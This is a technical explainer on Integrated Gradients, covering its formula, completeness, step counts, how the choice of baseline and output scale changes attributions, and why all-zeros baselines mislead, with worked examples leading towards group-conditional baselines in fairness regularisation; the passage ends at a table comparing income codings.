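# Baseline choice in Integrated Gradients and the use of group-conditional baselines in fairness regularisation

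## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and why does it need a baseline?

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and researchers have since applied it to retinal scans, heart recordings, text, molecules and tables of personal data. The method compares the input being explained with a second input, the baseline, and divides the difference between the model's two outputs among the input's features. The user must supply the baseline, and a different baseline generally gives a different explanation. This matters a good deal in one recent application, where fairness researchers use the average member of each protected group as a baseline and train models so that explanations change little between these baselines.

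IG is one of many feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. For a model that scores loan applications, these numbers might be +1.2 for income, −0.7 for existing debt and +0.1 for years at the current address. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the problem is underdetermined because there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of numbers would fit. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring a method to have certain properties, called axioms, but a method can satisfy them and still give a useless explanation.

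### Why the gradient is not enough

Attribution is easy in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Practitioners multiply each feature's value by its weight. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. The closest equivalent is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same.

The gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Take a model with a single feature, f(x) = min(x, 1), whose output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written in the form a small neural network would compute.) At x = 2 the output is 1, and small changes to x don't affect it. The gradient is therefore 0, and an explanation based on it would give x no credit, even though x is the only feature and the output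 would have been 0 at x = 0.

This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's output as a photograph gradually emerges from a baseline image. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so its gradient at the complete photograph is a poor guide to which pixels produced it.

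### The formula

IG gets round saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a model f, the attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The first factor is the change in feature i along this line. The second is the average gradient for that feature along the line, because the integral is over an interval of length 1. The formula multiplies the two for each feature, just as multiplying distance by average slope gives a change in height.

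In the example, with x = 2 and baseline 0, the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is how much the output rose.

An example with two features shows how Integrated Gradients splits credit. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Along the line from the baseline to the input, x₁ + x₂ equals 3α and reaches 1 at α = 1/3, so the average gradient is 1/3 for both features. The attributions are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, because x₁ moves twice as far from its baseline. The plain gradient at the input would give both features 0.

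In both cases the attributions add up to the change in the output. This property, completeness, holds in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

To prove that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for feature i at that point of the line. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the attributions on the right. The proof still holds if f has kinks like the one in min(x, 1), as long as the line crosses them rather than running along them.

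Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not each feature's share. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that a curved path from baseline to input would give the same total but generally different attributions for individual features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal credit, and the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. Averaging over several paths can give different attributions. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over paths, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer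 over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Computing the integral and checking it

For most networks an exact integral is out of reach, so software takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With five steps, the one-feature example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, but the true value is 1. With 51 steps, the estimate is 0.98.

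Completeness lets users detect such an error without knowing the right answer. They can add up the attributions, compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and raise m if the gap is large. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, the Captum software library uses 50 steps by default and can report the gap.

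Language models have tended to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps, then chose 500 for three model families and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for a few. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which covers models of the Earth system, recommends only 8 steps for people running the explanations on their own graphics hardware.

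A small completeness gap does not guarantee that each attribution is accurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the summed integral, but errors in individual features can have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. *GNN-VIEW* includes a useful second check, which measures how closely the attributions computed with m steps correlate with those computed with 2m steps.

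The user must also choose which output to explain. A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion itself causes saturation. For example, raising the logit from 6 to 7 raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.999. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, therefore apply IG to the logit, which they say gives more stable attributions during training.

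### Compared with what?

The IG formula requires a baseline x′, but other kinds of explanation need a comparison too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, treats explanations as contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In its example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice.

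An attribution likewise depends on the baseline. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the feature gets an attribution of 1 against a baseline of 0, but 0 against a baseline of 1, because the output there is already 1. Both values are correct, but each must be interpreted relative to its baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports the same dependence in a neural network trained on a simple chaotic system, where changing only the baseline changed the apparent importance of the variables.

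To choose a baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues started from how people assign blame. When we blame an event on a cause, we imagine the situation without that cause, and the baseline is meant to represent that imagined situation. They believed that most deep networks have a natural baseline, and they set two conditions for a good one.

The model's score at the baseline should be near zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as a division of the output without thinking about the baseline. A score near zero means that the model all but rules out the class if the output is a probability, but that it gives the class roughly even odds if the output is a logit.

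The baseline should also convey a complete absence of signal, which a low score alone does not ensure. Sundararajan and colleagues described a photograph of a microscope, altered almost invisibly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. It would meet the first condition, but using it as the baseline could leave traces of the microscope in explanations of elephant pictures. For image networks they recommended a black image, while noting that random noise also contains no objects. For text they replaced the numbers that represent each word with a vector of zeros. No real text corresponds to that vector, but they justified it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small values.

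The advice is much harder to follow for tabular data about people, because it is unclear what the absence of an age or an income would be, and zero is often a meaningful value. A group's average is one possible substitute.

### Fairness terms

A protected group is a group defined by an attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. If a bank has 600 male and 400 female applicants, sex divides them into two protected groups. Deleting the column for sex does not stop the bank's model's decisions from depending on sex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls that approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because other features can reveal the attribute.

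A proxy feature is one whose values differ between groups and so carry information about membership. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, built one into an artificial dataset. They coded group membership as 0 or 1 and gave each person a proxy value scattered closely around that number. Membership and the proxy each influenced the true label with a weight of 0.5. A model without the membership column could put a weight of about 1 on the proxy and lose very little accuracy.

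Equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive true label whom the model marks positive, and the false positive rate is the same share among people with a negative true label. Suppose that each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay a loan and 100 who would default. The model approves 80 of the repayers in one group and 60 in the other, along with 10 defaulters in each. The true positive rates then differ by 0.20, and the false positive rates are equal. Popoola and Sheppard add the two differences, which gives a gap of 0.20, while Wang and colleagues average them, which gives 0.10. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses before comparing published figures.

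Equalised odds depends only on the true labels, the model's decisions and the group memberships, not on how the model used the features. Researchers try to capture this with procedural fairness, which in this literature means that a model should reach its decisions in the same way for every group. They usually measure it through attributions. For example, suppose two applicants from different groups both repay their loans and both have logits 2.0 above the baseline's. For the first, income contributes 1.8 and postcode 0.2; for the second, income contributes 0.4 and postcode 1.6. Their attributions differ even though their outcomes match, which might point to a double standard or might simply reflect their different incomes and addresses.

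The two kinds of measure can disagree on real data. Wang and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used for predicting reoffending. They paired 100 African-American defendants with similar defendants of other races and tested whether attributions from a method called SHAP differed between the two sets. The average p-value was 0.619, far from significant, while the equalised-odds gap was 0.193, well over their limit of 0.10. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the attributions differed significantly (p = 0.012), but the equalised-odds gap of 0.089 was within the limit. The COMPAS result does not prove that the process was even-handed, since a test on 100 pairs can miss a real difference.

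Fairness regularisation brings such measures into training. A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows with its prediction errors. The developer adds a penalty for unfairness:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness penalty}.$$

The weight λ determines how much unfairness adds to the total loss. Suppose one candidate model has a prediction loss of 0.40 and a fairness gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 0.05. The first model has the lower total when λ = 0.1 (0.42 against 0.435), and the second does when λ = 1 (0.48 against 0.60). The totals are equal at λ = 0.2. Popoola and Sheppard use two separately weighted penalties, one for unequal outcomes, such as a gap in equalised odds, and one for differences between attributions.

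## How do attributions change when the baseline moves?

In a linear model, moving the baseline changes each feature's attribution by the same amount for everyone, but in a non-linear model the change also depends on the input.

Write the linear model as f(x) = w·x + c, where wⱼ is the weight of feature xⱼ and c is a constant. Its gradient for feature j is wⱼ at every point, so the average gradient along any line is also wⱼ. If b is the baseline, the IG formula reduces to

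$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;b) = w_j\,(x_j - b_j).$$

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives the same expression and treats IG as its extension to non-linear models, where the average gradient replaces the fixed weight. The constant c cancels because it adds the same amount to f(x) and f(b).

If the baseline moves from b to b + d, attribution j becomes wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ − dⱼ), so it changes by −wⱼdⱼ for every input. Suppose a lender's model gives income, in thousands of pounds, a weight of 0.1, and the lender raises the baseline income from 0 to 30. Every applicant's attribution for income falls by 3. It goes from 5 to 2 for someone who earns £50,000, and from 2 to −1 for someone who earns £20,000. The second applicant's attribution changes sign because 20 lies between the old baseline and the new one. The difference between the two applicants' attributions is 3 under either baseline.

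In a linear model, the difference between one person's attributions under two baselines depends only on the weights and the baselines, not on the person's features.

The choice of path makes no difference either. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution along any smooth path γ from b to x by integrating the gradient for feature j times the rate at which the path changes that feature. With a constant gradient, this gives

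$$\int_0^1 w_j\,\gamma_j'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = w_j\big(\gamma_j(1)-\gamma_j(0)\big) = w_j\,(x_j-b_j).$$

### Averages of baselines and the link to SHAP

A user who cannot settle on one baseline might average the IG attributions from several. In a linear model, a single calculation from the mean baseline gives the same result, because the average of wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ) over the baselines is wⱼ(xⱼ − b̄ⱼ), where b̄ⱼ is the mean of the bⱼ.

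If those baselines are the whole dataset, the result is closely related to SHAP, probably the best-known alternative to IG. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output over the data and reveals a person's feature values one at a time. A feature's attribution is the change in expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

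For a linear model with independent features, feature j contributes wⱼE[xⱼ] to the expected output before it appears, where E[xⱼ] is its mean, and wⱼxⱼ afterwards. Because the features are independent, the expected values of the others don't change. The expected output therefore changes by wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) in every order, so this is also the average over orders, and it equals IG with the mean as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary, though they print the model's constant c as the starting value. For the attributions to add up to f(x), the starting value has to be the model's output at the mean.

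IG from the mean and SHAP with conditional expectations can give different attributions when features are dependent. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂, and the two features are always equal in the dataset and have mean 0. At (3, 3) the output is 9, and IG from the mean gives (6, 3). SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added determines the value of the other, so it gets all 9, and the average is (4.5, 4.5).

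Some versions of the Shapley value ignore the correlation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes random baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a randomly drawn baseline. In a linear model, with baselines drawn from the data, it agrees with IG from the mean whether or not the features are independent. Here it gives (6, 3). Its drawback is that it evaluates the model at points such as (3, 0), which never occur in this dataset. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether to ignore the correlation, between those who object to such impossible inputs and those who object to confusing association with causation.

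Under any baseline, IG can also give credit to a feature that has no statistical association with the target. Suppose x₁ is a useful signal plus unrelated noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Although x₂ is unrelated to the signal, its attribution is −(x₂ − b₂), which is non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline, b₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists both IG and SHAP among the methods that give them credit. This is a fault if the user wants to know which features are related to the target, but correct if they want to know which features the model uses.

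### Two baselines with a score of zero

The model with w = (2, 1) and c = 0 outputs 7 for the input x = (3, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1. With the baseline (2, −4), they are 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and 1 × (1 + 4) = 5. The ranking of the two features reverses even though the model outputs 0 at both baselines.

These are two points on a line of baselines that all have a score of zero:

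| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| (2, −4) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| (4, −8) | 0 | −2 | 9 |

A user can get any split that adds up to 7 by choosing the baseline. Feature j gets an attribution of aⱼ when its baseline is bⱼ = xⱼ − aⱼ/wⱼ. For example, the baseline (1.25, −2.5) gives an even split of (3.5, 3.5). This works for any linear model whose weights are all non-zero, and the baseline's score is zero whenever the chosen attributions add up to f(x).

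Sundararajan and colleagues advise looking for a baseline with a near-zero score, but this fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how it is split among the features. The only guide they give for choosing among such baselines is their other condition, that the baseline should convey an absence of signal, and this condition has no formula.

The two explanations are still consistent. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline recovers the same weights in both cases: 6/3 = 2/1 = 2 for one feature and 1/1 = 5/5 = 1 for the other. Someone with the input, the baseline and the attributions can therefore reconstruct how the model works, whereas the rankings alone could give opposite impressions.

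### What non-linearity adds

A product is the simplest case in which features interact. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, and its average along the line from baseline to input is (x₂ + b₂)/2. The same reasoning applies to x₂, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1).$$

At the input (2, 3) the output is 6. The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, 3), the baseline (1, 0) gives (1.5, 4.5), and the baseline (0, 1) gives (4, 2). The output is zero at all three baselines.

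Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes only the first feature's baseline, but the second feature's attribution rises from 3 to 4.5, which can't happen in a linear model. The move shifts x₂/2 of attribution from x₁ to x₂, so the size of the shift depends on the input. At (2, 10), it would be 5 rather than 1.5.

Sarpong and Commey use the same function at (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives half of the attribution to each feature, while the baseline (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂ because x₁ already has its final value. They consider baseline dependence a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the attribution as the one correct answer.

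The path now matters too. Suppose we go from (0, 0) to (2, 3) by changing x₁ first. The output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to change, so x₂ gets all 6. Changing x₂ first gives all 6 to x₁.

Many models combine linear effects with interactions. IG's attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023), so we can treat the parts separately. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attribution to x₁ by −2 − x₂/2 and the attribution to x₂ by +x₂/2. The −2 is the same for everyone, but the x₂/2 terms depend on each person's value of x₂.

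Averaging the attributions from several baselines gives the same result as using their mean as the baseline if the model is linear, but the results can differ if it is non-linear. Let f(x) = x² and x = 1. With one feature, completeness determines the attribution from a baseline b, which is 1 − b². The baselines −1 and +1 each give an attribution of 0, so the average attribution is 0, whereas using their mean, 0, as the baseline gives an attribution of 1.

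With any number of features, the total attribution from the mean baseline exceeds the average total over the baselines by

$$\mathbb{E}[f(B)] - f(\mathbb{E}[B]),$$

where B is a randomly chosen baseline. In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1. When the baselines are the members of a group, the gap is the difference between the group's average score and the score of its average member, and a non-linear model can make those very different. Averaging attributions over a distribution of baselines is thus a distinct method in its own right.

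There is one kind of move whose effect is easy to work out even in a non-linear model. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers a baseline that slides a fraction s of the way along the straight line towards the input. The new attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;b_s) = (x_i-b_i)\int_s^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where b is the original baseline. This is the original integral with the part before s cut off, so each feature loses whatever credit it had built up by then. In a linear model all the attributions shrink by the same factor, 1 − s, and the ranking survives. In a non-linear model it may not. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at (2, 0.9), the baseline (0, 0) gives (1, 0.9). Sliding it halfway, to (1, 0.45), gives (0, 0.45), because x₁ did all its work in the first half.

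*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* averages attributions over baselines at every position on the line from the original baseline to the input. If each position has equal weight, the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output along the line, rather than minus its output at the original baseline. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, with an original baseline of 0, the average output is 0.75, so the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25.

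### Logits and probabilities

The choice of output decides whether the linear formula applies at all. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no decisions, the logit is linear in the features but the probability is not. IG on the logit therefore gives exactly wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ). For the probability p, the chain rule adds a factor to the gradient, the slope of p with respect to the logit z. This factor is the same for every feature at each point on the line, and integrating it gives

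$$\mathrm{IG}_j^{\text{prob}} = w_j\,(x_j-b_j)\;\frac{p(x)-p(b)}{z(x)-z(b)}$$

whenever the two logits differ.

For a given input and baseline, attributing the probability instead of the logit multiplies every attribution by the same factor, so their ranking and shares of the total stay the same. If the running example's output of 7 is a logit, the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of about (0.428, 0.071) on the probability scale instead of (6, 1).

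Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reduces feature 1's attribution by 2 on the logit scale and leaves feature 2's at 1. On the probability scale, feature 1's attribution falls to 0.095, and feature 2's falls from 0.071 to 0.024 even though its own baseline hasn't moved. This happens because the new baseline already has a probability of 0.88, which leaves a much smaller rise in probability to divide between the features.

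In a neural network the two outputs can produce different shares as well. Consider a logit built from two bent pieces:

$$z = 3\min(2x_1,\,1) + 3\max(2x_2-1,\,0).$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ raises the logit from 0 to 3 in the first half and x₂ raises it from 3 to 6 in the second half. IG gives (3, 3) on the logit but (0.453, 0.045) on the probability, because the probability has almost reached 1 before x₂ has any effect.

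Neither logits nor probabilities are clearly the right output to explain. A classifier with several classes computes one logit per class and converts the logits into probabilities with softmax. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering an image classifier so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of a late layer. The classifier's predictions and the heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change, but the heatmaps computed from logits became badly distorted. The paper used Grad-CAM, which turns gradients into a map of important image regions. IG is open to the same manipulation, because its attributions for the altered logit are the original ones plus the attributions for the added quantity.

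*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities over logits, partly because the usual training loss is written in terms of probabilities and treats logits as an intermediate step. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the question as still debated and points out that a logit heatmap can also highlight regions that support other classes. It proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap for the probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two options on image classifiers and found that methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities.

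The case for explaining the logit is stronger for yes-or-no decisions. A classifier with a single logit can't have a hidden common term, because the probability determines the logit. With several classes, explaining the difference between two logits has the same advantage, since anything added to both cancels. Papers don't always specify which output they explain. For example, the review of gradient methods by Wang and colleagues uses one symbol for "probability or logits".

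### What attributions leave undetermined

The attributions so far accurately describe a comparison between two points, the input and the baseline. Users often have other questions, such as what would happen if they changed a feature slightly. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that IG, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at questions of this kind. Its examples include identifying spurious features and advising people how to change an unfavourable decision.

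The result covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, with an average over baselines if there are several. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Together these properties imply that the attribution for feature j in such a model is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ), or the average of this over the baselines, so it depends on the values of fⱼ only at the input and the baselines.

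A one-feature example shows why this is a problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models get an attribution of 1, but near the input, increasing x raises A's output and lowers B's.

Now suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with x. The attribution is the same for both models, so the rule gives the answer "rises" with the same probability q for each. That answer is right for A and wrong for B, so the rule is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. The theorem extends this argument to models with many features and to any rule based on the attributions.

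The preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), sets out two assumptions that the impossibility result needs. The first is that some of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. If the baseline in the example were 0.9, model A's attribution would be 0.1 and model B's would be −0.2, both with the correct sign. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that bend as B does, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

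The theorem does not apply to linear models, because dividing an attribution by xⱼ − bⱼ gives the weight, which determines how the output responds to any change in that feature. IG satisfies completeness and linearity, but this does not make its attributions informative about the user's question. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because models that fit the data almost equally well can rank the same features in opposite orders.

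The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is a worst-case result, so it does not estimate how often trained networks behave like model B. Other tools are better for local questions. The plain gradient, which is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, is enough for very small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on nearby inputs. At 0.9 and 1.1, model A returns 0.9 and 1.1, while model B returns 1.2 and 0.8.

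## Why is an all-zeros baseline often a poor choice?

Many users never choose a baseline and compare the input with a vector of zeros. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls zero "the canonical choice", and Sarpong and Commey describe it as the default in many implementations but "often pathological". The meaning of zero depends on the feature and its encoding, and IG includes no check that zero represents an absence.

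### Features that equal their baseline

IG multiplies by the difference between a feature and its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline gets no attribution, however strongly the model responds to it. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution and very dark ones get little. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts are missing from the explanation of the label "killer whale". Using a different colour only shifts the problem to pixels of that colour, so with a blue baseline, blue pixels get no attribution.

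The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal. A model might rate the patient as high-risk because of that value, but an all-zeros baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of 0.

With an all-zeros baseline, IG gives no attribution to a blood sugar value of zero. In a sense this is correct, since blood sugar can't explain how the patient differs from a baseline with the same value. The baseline is meant to represent missing features, which IG shouldn't highlight, but this justifies the result only if a zero in the data means "missing". Ancona and colleagues point out that the baseline has to be a possible input value, so a real reading equal to the baseline looks the same as a placeholder for a missing one.

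Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, saw the same failure to highlight dark objects and tested how well Integrated Gradients identified important regions with different baselines. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with random noise, one at a time, and tracked the classifier's score. Lower results are better because they mean the score fell faster. On one network, the zero baseline got 23.63 and a single random-noise baseline got 21.51. On another, the results were 22.87 and 21.05. The test may favour noise baselines, though, because it also uses noise to remove the patches.

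### Zero as a real value or an impossible one

An all-zeros baseline gives a blood sugar of zero no attribution, and it can make a dangerously low reading above zero appear to protect the patient. Suppose a risk score is max(4 − x, 0), where x is blood sugar in millimoles per litre, so that risk rises as x falls below 4. A patient with a dangerously low level of 2 has a score of 2. The score at the zero baseline is 4, so blood sugar gets an attribution of −2. With a healthy baseline of 5, where the score is 0, the attribution is +2.

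Other features have similar problems. An income of zero describes someone without earnings, who may well be in a lender's data, but an age of zero describes a newborn, who won't be. A year of birth of zero is even further from any real applicant. If a model gives year of birth a weight of −0.02, applicants born in 1960 and 1990 get attributions of −39.2 and −39.8. These would be much larger than the attributions of most other features, yet they barely differ between the two applicants. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, explain that when the baseline is far from the data, the distance to it dominates the attributions, so members of different classes get similar ones.

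An all-zeros baseline causes a different problem for categorical features. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) consider a feature with four unordered categories coded 0, 1, 2 and 3. Zero is just the first category, and they argue that using it as a baseline makes the attributions meaningless.

With an all-zeros baseline, the attributions for a two-category feature depend on which category is coded as 0. If a column codes women as 0 and men as 1, and a linear model gives it a weight of 0.5, then sex gets an attribution of 0.5 for every man and 0 for every woman. If the developer swaps the codes, the weight becomes −0.5 and the constant rises by 0.5, so all predictions stay the same. But sex now gets −0.5 for every woman and 0 for every man. An auditor could conclude that the model uses sex only for men, or only for women, depending on this arbitrary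 choice.

One-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. This avoids singling out one category, but the all-zeros vector then describes a person who belongs to no category. No such person exists, so nothing in the training data determines how the model should score them.

### The same model under different coding

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that recoding the data can change an explanation without changing the model's predictions. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of white-on-black images. Pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0.

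The second network differed from the first only in its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b and the inputs shift by m, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift. Both networks therefore gave the same output and the same gradient for every image, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate.

With a zero baseline, IG nevertheless produced different heatmaps for the two networks. To see why, write f₁ and f₂ for the networks, so that f₂(x + m) = f₁(x). Substituting this into the IG formula gives

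$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{f_2}(x+m;\,b) = \mathrm{IG}_i^{f_1}(x;\,b-m).$$

Using baseline b for the second network is therefore the same as using b − m for the first. Here m is −1 at every pixel, so a zero baseline for the second network corresponds to a baseline of 1, a white image, for the first. If both networks use a zero baseline, the first network's heatmap compares the digit with black, while the second's compares it with white.

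The two explanations match only if the baseline shifts with the data. A uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset meets this condition because it is black in both codings, with a value of 0 in the first and −1 in the second. It no longer does so when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to compensate. A uniform image cannot shift by different amounts at different pixels and stay uniform, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG heatmaps under both the zero and the black baseline.

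They also drew a cat and calculated a shift that would make it appear in the explanation of one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from both baselines, although the network's prediction did not change.

One reference point passed all these tests. It is used in PatternAttribution, a version of the related method Deep Taylor Decomposition, and depends on the covariance between inputs and outputs, which doesn't change when constants are added to the inputs. The equation above implies that IG would also pass if its baseline were each pixel's mean, since the means shift with the data. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a remedy but warn that it would not cover every transformation.

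Whether this is a flaw in IG is debatable. The two networks are different functions of their inputs, and IG correctly compares each input with the baseline it was given. But a user who supplies zeros may not know which comparison they are making. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same MNIST digits from −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey, so across the two papers an all-zeros image can be black, white or grey.

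### What zero means after standardisation

Developers often standardise tabular data before training a neural network. They subtract each feature's training mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Standardising the training data gives every feature a mean of 0, so the zero vector is the average of the training data. A "zero baseline" reported for standardised data is therefore a mean baseline.

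The lender's linear model has a weight of 0.1 per £1,000 of income. Suppose training incomes have a mean of £35,000, a standard deviation of £15,000 and a minimum of £8,000. In standardised units the weight is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. An applicant earning £50,000 has z = 1, and one earning £20,000 has z = −1. The table compares the attributions for income from a zero baseline under three codings, including min–max scaling, which maps the lowest training value to 0 and the highest to 1.

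| Coding of income | Income that zero represents | Attribution at £50,000 | Attribution at £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds | £0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Min–max scaled | £8,000 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Standardised | £35,000 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

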